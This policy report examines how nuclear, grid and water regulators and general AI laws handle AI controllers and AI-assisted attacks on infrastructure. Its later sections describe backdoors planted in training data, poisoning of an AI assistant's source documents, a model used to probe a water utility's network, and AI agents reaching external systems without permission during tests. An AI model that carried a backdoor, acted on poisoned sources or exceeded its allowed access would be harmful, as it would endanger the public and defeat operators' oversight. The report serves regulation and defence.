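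A new plant could therefore receive a demand from the grid, check it and change its output without a person's approval. The section does not limit the automated system to conventional software, so an AI controller could do the checking. The NRC would still have to accept the plant's design and staffing plan first. Because developers can now try to remove human approval of each change in power, the quality of the NRC's review matters more.

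The framework also drops the single-failure criterion, an older rule that safety functions must survive the loss of any one component. The NRC says it replaces the criterion with a broader risk assessment, backed by several layers of protection and performance monitoring. According to a copy of the rule on CustomsMobile, operators who later change a plant must check, among other things, that they have not weakened those layers more than minimally. An AI controller that replaced both a person and an independent backup would probably fail that check.

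Part 53 plants may choose a cybersecurity rule that requires "reasonable assurance" of protection, with a programme proportionate to the harm an attack could cause (CustomsMobile, *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*). Existing plants must provide "high assurance". The lighter standard makes sense for a small reactor that cannot release much radiation, but remote operation gives an attacker more targets.

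Part 53 partly supports the case for safety regulators, because the NRC wrote rules for automated plants before anyone had built one. But it also shows that the NRC can loosen its rules, and political pressure could lead it to loosen them further. *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* reports that in July 2026 the agency proposed another rewrite of its licensing and oversight rules, more than 550 pages long. A final version is expected in December.

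### The NRC's review of its own rules

In June 2023 the NRC began checking whether its rules were adequate for AI. The Southwest Research Institute, a research contractor, wrote the resulting report, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The reviewers went through the NRC's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe methods NRC staff will accept for meeting the regulations. The report, published in October 2024, found the framework "generally sufficient", in the NRC's words, with some areas where more guidance might help.

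The reviewers found possible gaps in 71 guides, or about one in seven, and sorted them into eight categories. Three concern guides that assume people are present. These guides describe manual actions that AI might take over, set conditions for control rooms that might stand empty, or cover staff training and the design of equipment for human use. Another four concern guides written with conventional software and equipment in mind:

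- software for critical applications
- special computations
- tests before and during a plant's start-up
- periodic testing, monitoring and reporting.

The eighth category is support for radiation safety.

The review found that standards from professional societies did not readily fill these gaps. It recommended four new guides covering data quality, testing for rare events, designs that fail safely, and checking AI's computations and predictions. It also suggested running a pilot programme and studying how other agencies handle AI. Lamb, in *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*, names the US regulators of medicines and aviation as possible models.

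"Generally sufficient" is a modest finding. The reviewers assessed whether the rules could accommodate AI, so their conclusion is little evidence that an AI controller would be safe. The gaps also matter in practice, because a utility with a feedwater model would need to know how to test it for rare events and make it fail safely, and the reviewers wanted new guides on both.

In February 2025 Matt Dennis, an NRC data scientist who leads work on AI, said the rules were "fairly flexible enough to adapt to artificial intelligence" (Nextgov, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*, 2025). In September he told a workshop that without guidance, both applicants and NRC reviewers find it hard to judge whether an application is complete (Dennis, *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, 2025). His working group had considered nine ways forward. It preferred various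 kinds of guidance, including a single guide for all AI, and considered both new binding rules and no change to be among the less desirable options.

The group's preference for guidance over regulations is reasonable while nearly all the industry's AI is advisory. Guidance is quicker to write and revise, and staff can start with the tools plants are using. But guidance does not bind an operator as a regulation does. The group also based its preference on the uses of AI known at the time, which did not include the control experiment at PUR-1.

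The NRC held its next AI workshop on 15 September 2026. The NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* advertised demonstrations of the agency's own AI tools and updates on its regulatory plans and research. The NRC's notice classed the workshop as an information meeting, at which the agency does not make rules. The NRC's *Super Intelligence* takes its title from the term that a presidential order of 29 September 2026 substituted for "AI". It lists the agency's accomplishments as a steering committee, the September workshop and a strategic plan, but no new guide for licensing AI in plants.

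Research on how to judge an application had gone further. The NRC and two national laboratories, Argonne and Sandia, had run a "tabletop" exercise in which they evaluated, on paper, a machine-learning system that monitors the condition of equipment. They presented a draft report in March 2026. That system only advises, so even this exercise did not cover a system like the feedwater controller.

### Judging the whole system

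A joint paper on AI by three nuclear regulators supports the case for a regulator that knows the plant. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sorts uses of AI by how much harm a failure could do and how much the AI does without people.

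| | People can check the output before acting on it | The AI acts, with little or no time for people to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure would have little or no effect on safety or security** | Operators may have the most freedom | Operators must maintain the model so that its performance does not decline |
| **Failure could seriously affect safety or security** | Operators need a robust way to check the output, for example when AI helps to design a safety system | The AI must work properly, or sturdier equipment must limit the damage, for example when AI optimises control or protection |

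Placing a tool in the table can be hard without knowing the plant. The three regulators give the example of an AI system that studies a turbine's maintenance records and recommends less maintenance. Poor advice could cause more unexpected turbine shutdowns. Each one can force the reactor to shut down as well, which puts extra demands on its safety systems. The AI system could therefore make the reactor less safe even though it only advises people about the turbine.

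The regulators also point out that no method exists to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail. It is still disputed whether engineers can show by other means that such a component is reliable. The paper's main answer is to build safety into the equipment around the model. For example, a conventional device could pass on the feedwater model's instructions only when they fell within a safe range. The valve would then never receive an instruction for a dangerous flow, so engineers would not need to know why the model had produced it.

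Setting that range takes detailed knowledge of the plant. A flow that is right at half power is too little at full power, so the limits have to change with the state of the reactor. An expert in machine learning could test the model thoroughly and still not know which flows would damage the plant. The safety regulator has little experience with AI, but its knowledge of the plant is a better argument for giving it the job.

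The lack of a failure probability also causes trouble under the US rules. A utility that cannot estimate how often its model will fail may struggle to show, under section 50.59, that the likelihood of a malfunction has increased no more than minimally. It could make a qualitative argument, since the section does not require a number. Part 53 gives more weight to risk assessments, and an assessment that leaves out the AI's failures could make a plant look safer than it is.

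The three regulators wrote that their paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and each country may reject a use of AI that another has accepted. They admitted that existing standards for nuclear AI do not give enough assurance where a failure would have serious consequences, and they did not expect specialised standards soon. They also left AI-assisted hacking of nuclear sites outside the paper's scope, so it offers little reassurance to anyone who thinks hostile states are the main threat.

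AI can fail but may still reduce the danger to people in some cases. Workers sometimes handle radioactive material through gloves built into a sealed box. The regulators suggest that an AI system might do this work with a negligible chance of damaging the box and spare workers a dose of radiation. A safety regulator can compare these risks because it already regulates both, whereas a body concerned only with sabotage would have no reason to count the avoided dose.

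Regulators have begun to practise on realistic cases. The ONR and Britain's Environment Agency examined two uses of AI in a "sandbox", a trial in which companies and regulators work through a proposal without a formal decision. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* explains that a separate, independent team would assess any real application, which reduces the risk that officials approve a design they helped to shape. US companies asked the NRC for a similar scheme in 2024. An international group convened by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency wrote a mock safety and security case for AI that monitors a nuclear plant in real time, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026).

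### Sectors with weaker regulators

Critics can accept all of this for nuclear power but object that few other sectors have a regulator like the NRC. The American grid and water systems show how large the difference can be.

In 2003 a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Two years later Congress authorized mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. The industry-funded North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) drafts the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them for the United States. The commission approved NERC's first full set of cybersecurity standards, known as Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP), in 2008. In 2019 NERC proposed fining an unnamed company $10 million for 127 violations.

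Under the CIP standards, a utility ranks its control systems by how badly their loss or misuse could affect the grid. For the more important systems, it must restrict electronic access, keep a record of the approved software and authorise any change to it. It must also manage risks from its suppliers. An AI controller in a major control centre would have to meet these requirements, but the utility would not need a licence for it. The standards protect computers against intruders but do not test whether a model that nobody has hacked makes good decisions about the grid. They also largely leave out the local lines that carry power to homes.

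Water is much less tightly regulated than nuclear power. The United States has roughly 150,000 public water systems, many of them tiny, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) shares their oversight with the states. In March 2023 the EPA issued a memorandum telling states to include cybersecurity in their periodic inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa, joined by two associations of water suppliers, challenged it in court, arguing that the agency had created a new obligation without the authority to do so. A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October.

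The withdrawal left in place a 2018 law that requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks every five years, including risks to their computers. The systems certify to the EPA that they have done the assessment but do not have to submit it. The law does not require federal approval before a water company lets AI run its pumps.

Defenders of sector regulation reply that a weak regulator should be strengthened. The EPA's memorandum led to a dispute over legal authority, which Congress could settle. A security body would also need legal authority over water companies and would have to hire water engineers. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in 2024 proposed a body for water modelled on NERC. The American Water Works Association, which had fought the EPA's memorandum, supported the idea.

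This reply is convincing about where the rules should eventually come from, but it offers little protection in the meantime. The grid took about three years to go from a new law to its first full set of cybersecurity standards, and it started with fewer and richer companies than the water sector has. Sharing secret evidence is also hardest in the water sector. A government worried about AI in pumping stations therefore now has a much stronger reason to turn to a security body than one worried about AI in reactors.

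Even strong regulators in every sector could miss a flaw in software that several sectors share. The NRC could find a fault in a model that controls reactor pumps and order every nuclear plant to correct it, but it has no power to give the same order to a water company that bought the model from the same supplier.

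## The cases for a general AI law and for voluntary standards

Supporters of a general AI law want it to bind the company that supplies the software, whichever sectors its customers are in. Supporters of voluntary standards think the technology is changing too fast for binding rules and want experts to publish advice that each operator can adapt. The European Union has adopted a general law. The US government has mostly relied on voluntary standards, but with security officials in charge.

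### One law for every sector

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts some of its heaviest duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Point 2 of Annex III, which lists such uses, covers AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the 2024 text, a component counts as a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property.

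This probably includes an AI controller, although the Act's preamble suggests otherwise. The preamble describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure or control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. A waterworks needs the system that runs its pumps, so on a strict reading of the preamble the Act would cover the pressure monitor but not the controller. The Act's definition, however, would include the controller, because a faulty one can burst a pipe. A preamble helps courts interpret an EU law but cannot override it.

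Suppose a firm sells water companies a model that detects burst mains and closes valves. Before the sale, the firm must:

- identify the model's risks and reduce them, and keep doing so for as long as the model is in use
- check that the training data suit the purpose, and look for gaps in them
- write technical documentation and make the system keep automatic logs
- tell buyers how accurate the model is and when it might fail
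- design the system so that people can oversee it, override it and stop it
- make it accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose.

After the sale, the firm must correct faults and warn its customers about them. If the model causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the firm must tell the authorities within two days of finding out. The water company must follow the instructions, put trained people in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months, and stop using the model if it becomes dangerous. Either company risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

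The best argument for such a law is that many sites can share the same flaw. If one water company discovers that the model misses burst pipes in freezing weather, the supplier has to fix the problem for all its customers, including any gas or heating companies. National authorities can also order the supplier to withdraw the model. This protects a small waterworks even if it employs nobody who understands machine learning and its government has not yet built a water regulator as strong as the nuclear one.

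The Act also accounts for developers who cannot know how their general-purpose models will be used. A utility that gives an ordinary language model a high-risk job, such as deciding when to close a safety valve, takes on the supplier's duties itself.

The main reply is that a supplier of AI for infrastructure assesses its own system and declares that it complies, and nobody outside the company has to check its work before the sale. US nuclear operators also review some of their own changes, but they know their plant, while a supplier with 200 customers doesn't know which flows would damage each customer's pipes. The supplier can also decide that its product is not high-risk if the model performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, though it has to document its reasons.

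The Act is more permissive about learning systems than the US rules for changes to existing reactors. A supplier can describe in advance how its model will change as it learns, and changes within that description do not require a new assessment. This provision would suit a leak detector that adjusts to the seasons. It would be a much weaker safeguard for a scheme as open-ended as the "continuous evolution" proposed for ADANES, because the same firm would write the description and assess it.

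Defenders of a general law can answer that it adds to sector regulation rather than replacing it. The supplier proves that its model is sound in general, and the safety regulator decides whether the model can be used in a particular plant. Member states also choose which authorities enforce the Act, so a government could make its energy regulator responsible for enforcement in infrastructure. I think this answer works for countries with strong sector regulators, but a country with a weak water regulator would have little check on whether a model suits a particular water plant.

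### Reactors, national security and the delay

Annex III does not mention nuclear power. The most likely reading is that the Act covers AI that protects a nuclear plant's grid connection, while AI that helps to protect the reactor core stays with the national nuclear regulator. The plain wording seems to include nuclear plants because they supply electricity, but the Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from a 2022 EU directive on resilience. The preamble to that directive covers only the parts of a nuclear plant that transmit electricity and leaves the specifically nuclear parts to nuclear law, which the EU makes under the separate Euratom treaty. No court has had reason to test this reading, because the duties have not started.

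Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, regardless of who uses it. A model that balances the public grid serves to supply electricity, so a government could not exempt it just by declaring the grid vital to national security. A separate model that an intelligence service uses only to detect foreign hackers on the same grid would be exempt. The Article also preserves member states' powers over national security, so a government can impose security orders in addition to the Act's requirements.

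The high-risk duties for infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. Systems already on the market by the new date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must eventually comply. A private utility could therefore buy a controller in 2027 and run it for years outside the high-risk rules, as long as its design does not change significantly.

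### Montana's duty to write a policy

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly limits government. The state may restrict the private use of computers for lawful purposes only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. But the Act also requires anyone who lets AI control critical infrastructure, in whole or in part, to write a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian federal body. A plan prepared under federal requirements also satisfies the Act.

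Montana's law requires a policy for AI controllers in every sector, which is broader than most American law. But the operator writes the policy after deploying the system and doesn't need a regulator to approve it, whereas a nuclear operator needs its safety analysis first. The law might make a careless water company think about its AI, but it would not stop the company from switching on a bad controller.

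### What voluntary guidance can offer

The most detailed advice on AI controllers is the December 2025 guidance on operational technology. Its authors are nine agencies from seven countries: the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The American contributors include the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, and the FBI. CISA and its partners organise their advice under four principles:

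1. Understand AI, including its particular risks and how developers build it securely.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task, and protect the plant data it would use.
3. Establish governance, which means deciding who is responsible and testing the system thoroughly.
4. Build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

The second principle starts with the question of whether an established tool would do the job. The agencies illustrate it with a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days in advance. The company notes that a bad prediction could lead it to replace good equipment too early. It requires false alarms to be rare and sets targets that include 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. If the AI misses those targets, managers have a reason to remove it, whatever anyone thinks of AI in general.

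The agencies' firmest warning is that large language models, which can invent plausible falsehoods, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. The warning does not rule out using a language model to find a repair manual, or running a small predictive model inside a controller.

When AI controls equipment, CISA advises operators to limit active control without a person in the loop, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. Where a model keeps updating the control logic, the operator should add safety thresholds, readings from other sensors, or points where a person must step in. The operator should also decide in advance how badly the model may perform before the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Staff need to keep practising manual operation so that they can take over when needed.

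Some industrial devices now include AI that may need an internet connection to work. The agencies also tell operators to demand contracts that require suppliers to disclose AI features, explain where the models run, and let the operator turn the features off. They prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent route back into the control network.

Supporters of voluntary standards have a good reason to want guidance to come before legislation. Most technical standards for AI are designed for office IT systems, according to CISA, and researchers have not settled whether tools for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for industrial control. A legislature that wrote detailed rules now would have to guess. The EU's delay supports this argument, since the EU passed its law first and the standards were then late. Guidance can also be adopted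 across borders quickly, because the nine agencies did not need seven parliaments to agree.

Voluntary standards have international support. The New Delhi Declaration, issued at the latest in a series of AI summits that began in Britain in 2023, stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", MeriTalk reported. At the same summit the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said he favoured regulating sector by sector. Such regulation can still be strict, as the NRC's licences show.

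The document's weakness is that it imposes no requirements. Under its disclaimer, "all actions taken under this document are voluntary." A water company that lets a language model control its chlorine pumps could ignore the guidance without breaking any rule, and no inspector would check. Large utilities with their own engineers are the most likely to follow the advice and probably need it least. Small utilities may have no one who can test a model in a simulated plant, even with good instructions.

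### US policy since June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gives security agencies a large role in examining frontier models. The NSA's director uses a classified test to decide which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

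Developers do not have to take part. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, warns of gaps if major developers decline, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the administration had required Anthropic, a leading AI developer, to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Officials evidently had some way to compel a developer outside the voluntary scheme.

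The order does little about AI controllers. It treats AI as a way to attack or defend a power station, and the classified test measures hacking ability. Like the senators' 2024 framework, the order therefore misses small models that control equipment such as valves. For utilities, the practical benefits are better access to defensive tools and a clearing house, led by the Treasury with the NSA and CISA, that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs.

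*IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, by Rosen and O'Brien, collects comments from researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Jam Kraprayoon pointed out that access to a powerful model will not by itself protect organisations with tight budgets and few security staff. Christopher Covino wanted the Energy Department's laboratories to develop AI for operational technology and test it with the companies that would use it. O'Brien warned that AI agents installed to defend infrastructure bring new risks. His warning matters here because a defensive agent that can disconnect a controller is itself an AI controller.

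In early August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. Anyone can normally read and adopt a voluntary standard, but that advantage is lost when the rulebook is private.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, signed by Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length. The company would monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, an internal team would check the monitoring, an outside auditor would check it again, and an independent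 board committee would receive the results. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

The promise about hacking matters for infrastructure because a model that breaks out of a test could end up in a utility's network. But the Accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. It also does not bind anyone who installs AI in a plant. Atomic Canyon and Nuclearn, whose tools US reactors use, have not signed it.

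According to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, Trump's order of the same day renamed AI "super intelligence" but keeps the existing legal definition for now and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new one to Congress. The new name therefore did not bring any new system under regulation.

### An intelligence chief without a rulebook

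On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. None of the four runs a body that licenses infrastructure, although the Force is supposed to consult companies that operate infrastructure.

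The White House had published few details, but reporters obtained the charter. Hindustan Times reports that the Force will examine threats to the water supply and sectors including energy, transport, agriculture and emergency services. The Force will also consider whether AI laboratories should be legally required to report security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian account of POLITICO's reporting, adds that the NSA is a member and that the White House chief of staff can extend the Force's work or transfer its functions to another agency.

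The Force has 120 days to report to the president. Counting from the announcement, the report is due on about 1 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the Force as starting work in mid-October, which would make the report due nearly two weeks later.

Clayton has talked like a regulator, saying on 17 October that "the American people want to know the government is the cop on the beat," according to MeriTalk. He was responding partly to news that Anthropic's AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing. Clayton said officials had immediately told the company to help those affected and prevent a repeat. But the Force's formal task is to recommend measures, and its approach builds on the voluntary Accord.

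On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force that includes its National Security Division. *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Bracewell, explains that the task force will coordinate investigations and lawsuits involving AI. It can enforce existing law against a criminal who uses AI to attack a pipeline, but its advice on new rules is meant to promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

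On 3 December, members of the Force met the Accord's signatories and agreed on deadlines. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors could therefore be hired a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. If the Force reports around 1 February, it will have almost no evidence of whether the promises worked.

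Who leads and whether the rules bind are separate choices, and governments have already made them in every combination:

| | Voluntary | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| **Security bodies lead** | The December 2025 guidance; the review of frontier models under Executive Order 14409 | CISA's directives to civilian federal agencies |
| **Civilian bodies lead** | NIST's risk management framework | The NRC's licences; the EU AI Act |

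Executive Order 14409 contains both combinations in the top row. It orders CISA to issue binding directives on the government's own computers but lets private developers refuse a review. Putting an intelligence chief in charge may give the government better information about threats, but he still needs legal authority to make a water company disconnect its AI. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that the Force lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

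Voluntary standards can also become binding even if the same organisations keep writing them. Montana's law makes operators take account of frameworks that began as advice, and the EU expects companies to show compliance through technical standards. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. The US grid already has such an organisation, NERC, but its standards bind utilities only because Congress authorised mandatory standards. If an AI organisation lacked similar backing, companies could ignore its standards, even if they were just as good.

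## How an AI-related infrastructure catastrophe could happen

AI has not caused any publicly known disaster at a power station, grid or waterworks. The evidence that it could comes from incidents involving ordinary software and from tests of what AI models can do. A catastrophe could begin with an AI controller that makes a mistake, an attacker who corrupts the controller, or an attacker who uses AI to break into conventional equipment. Any of these could cause a local failure that spreads across a grid or into other sectors. Each of the three causes has different safeguards against it, so a rule that deals with faulty controllers may do nothing to stop an attacker.

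None of the six incidents below involved AI, but they show which barriers have held.

| Date | Target | Effect | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2003 | Davis-Besse nuclear plant, Ohio | The Slammer worm disabled a safety display for nearly five hours | The reactor was already shut down, and an analogue backup still worked |
| About 2009–10 | Natanz enrichment plant, Iran (Stuxnet) | Malware changed the speed of centrifuges while operators saw normal readings; about 1,000 machines may have broken | The malware acted only on equipment that matched its target |
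| December 2015 | Three Ukrainian electricity distributors | Attackers opened circuit breakers remotely, and about 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours | Crews went to the substations and closed the breakers by hand |
| 2017 | A Saudi petrochemical plant (Triton) | Attackers put malware into the controllers of the safety system | The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down |
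| 2019 | Kudankulam nuclear plant, India | Malware entered the administrative network | The reactor's controls were on a separate network |
| April 2025 | The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal | Voltage rose out of control, and more than 50 million people lost power for much of the day | Lines to France disconnected automatically, which protected the rest of Europe |

The repair crews in Ukraine and the analogue instruments in Ohio were useful because malware couldn't reach them. At the Saudi plant, however, the attackers had already got into the system meant to prevent an explosion, and they seem to have triggered the shutdown by mistake. An AI controller would be most dangerous if it replaced safeguards like these or could switch them off.

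### An AI controller makes a mistake

Suppose a model that controls a reactor's feedwater misreads a sensor and sends too little water. Several barriers would have to fail before the mistake caused a large release of radiation:

1. **Automatic shutdown.** Instruments separate from the model detect the low water level and trigger the control rods, which stop the chain reaction within seconds.
2. **Backup cooling.** The fuel still produces about 7% of its full heat just after shutdown and around 1% several hours later. Other pumps have to remove that heat, using diesel generators or batteries if the grid is down.
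3. **The fuel casing and reactor vessel.** These metal barriers hold in the radioactive material unless the fuel overheats.
4. **Containment.** A thick, sealed building surrounds the vessel and is designed to hold what escapes from it.

The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 began with a loss of feedwater. The reactor shut down automatically, but a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, concluded that the system held too much water, and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, although the containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material.

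The backup cooling had worked until people misdiagnosed the problem and overrode it. An advisory tool like Nuclearn's, which helps engineers diagnose alarms, could be as dangerous as a controller if it gave operators the same wrong diagnosis.

Failing to warn operators of a problem can do as much harm as giving them bad advice. Before the North American blackout of August 2003, alarm software at an Ohio utility stopped working without anyone noticing. The operators did not realise that their power lines were failing, so they did nothing to relieve the strain, and the failures spread to neighbouring grids. The software was conventional, but a utility that relied on AI to detect faults could miss them in the same way.

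Waterworks have fewer barriers than reactors. If a model set the chlorine dose too high, the dosing pump's capacity would limit the dose, a separate sensor might raise an alarm, and the water would usually sit in a tank for some time before anyone drank it. But a small waterworks might have no one on duty to respond to the alarm.

Safety regulation is the best way to deal with mistakes such as a model misreading a sensor, because a regulator can require that shutdown systems and alarms do not depend on the model. Intelligence about hostile states would not reveal such mistakes.

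### An attacker corrupts the controller

An attacker can try to defeat several barriers at once. Stuxnet damaged centrifuges and hid the damage from the people who might have stopped it. The Triton attackers targeted a plant's safety system, which would have been the last automatic defence if they had later made the plant run dangerously.

To cause a meltdown by corrupting the feedwater model, an attacker would have to change the model or its data, then get past any device that limits the model's instructions, and disable both the automatic shutdown and the backup cooling. Many US reactors still use analogue circuits for shutdown, which nobody can reprogram over a network. This attack is therefore much harder at a reactor than at a pumping station where one controller does everything.

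AI gives attackers new ways in. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review published in August by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes how someone could plant a hidden "backdoor" in a model's training data. The model would behave normally until it met a particular set of conditions, so it could pass every test that did not include them.

The review illustrates a related danger with a hypothetical grid company that buys an AI assistant from a supplier. The assistant consults manuals, fault reports and notes on the grid's layout. An attacker alters one of these sources, and during an emergency the assistant recommends a switching operation that looks correct but is unsafe. The operator is tired and short of time, so she accepts it. Other software then reuses the false information, which makes the mistake harder to find.

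Network separation might not prevent this attack, because the false information arrives through a supplier the company trusts. The remaining barriers are an operator who knows the grid well enough to doubt the advice, independent readings to check it against, and protective equipment that disconnects overloaded lines. Thapa and colleagues add that tools for listing an AI system's dependencies are still immature, so a company may not know which sources it needs to protect.

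Cybersecurity rules can require operators to control updates and keep a version of the model they can restore. Duties on suppliers matter just as much, since an attack may begin on the supplier's computers. National security bodies can help more against deliberate attacks than against honest mistakes, because an intelligence service may be the first to learn that a foreign state has tampered with a model.

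### An attacker uses AI against ordinary controls

In this case the target does not have to contain any AI. This is also the only route for which there were real attempts in 2026 as well as theory.

In January 2026 attackers broke into the office network of a Mexican water utility and used Anthropic's Claude to explore it. Claude identified a device connected to the water controls, protected by a single password, as a possible way in, according to HeadTopics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも 元米軍のセキュリティ専門家が警鐘*, a Japanese account of a briefing by the head of the industrial security firm Dragos. The attackers then failed to get into the controls, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*.

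In August the NSA (2026) and other US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against a family of Siemens industrial controllers. The targets included energy, water, chemical and food companies. The activity was mainly reconnaissance and testing rather than confirmed destruction, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*.

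More damaging attacks had taken place a month earlier. Hackers hit more than 30 American water utilities in a coordinated campaign, and suspected Iranian hackers disabled a small British power generator for four days, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026). Some American towns had changes in water pressure and told residents to boil their water. The British government said the wider energy system had not been at risk, according to LBC's *UK power generator forced to shut down for four days*.

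AI may have played a part in the American attacks. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the AI-generated scripts targeted a type of device that was central to the attacks. This doesn't show that the attacks would have failed without AI. Sabin does not report any use of AI in the British attack.

Experts told Sabin that AI had not fundamentally changed how hackers get into these systems. Attackers once had to buy an industrial controller or study its manuals before attacking it, and AI reduces the time and expertise they need. The weaknesses are old and often simple. Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* describes a Pennsylvania pumping station whose controller was on the internet with its original password when hackers reached it in 2023. The staff disconnected the controller and ran the station by hand. Hammer also points out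 that no cyberattack has blacked out the US grid or delivered contaminated water to an American tap.

#### What the 2026 tests found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures their hacking ability on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's office network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A second range, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology (OT).

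In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", in 3 of 10 attempts. It failed to finish "Cooling Tower" because it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment. A month later, a newer version of the model finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

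An AI model can therefore carry out a complete attack on a simulated industrial target. But the models started with access to the network, nobody defended it, and they faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A real plant may also have safety devices that a hacker cannot reach. The results are most worrying for small utilities with weak security, which resemble the test ranges more closely than a nuclear plant does.

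According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), its GPT-6 Astra model can find unknown flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside evaluation, found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. These findings are compatible if "well-protected" means less than "fully hardened". Many waterworks do not meet either standard of protection.

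A catastrophe may not always require a human attacker. OpenAI and other organisations disclosed that AI agents reached external systems without permission during tests in 2026.

Frenos, a security company, tested whether models could plan attacks on water and power systems. Three leading commercial models produced workable plans in about 90% of attempts, while the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify) did so in 36%. The models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed they had access they lacked. Frenos sells protection against such attacks, and causing a real blackout is much harder than producing a plan that works in a simulation, so these percentages are weak evidence of how likely an attack is to succeed.

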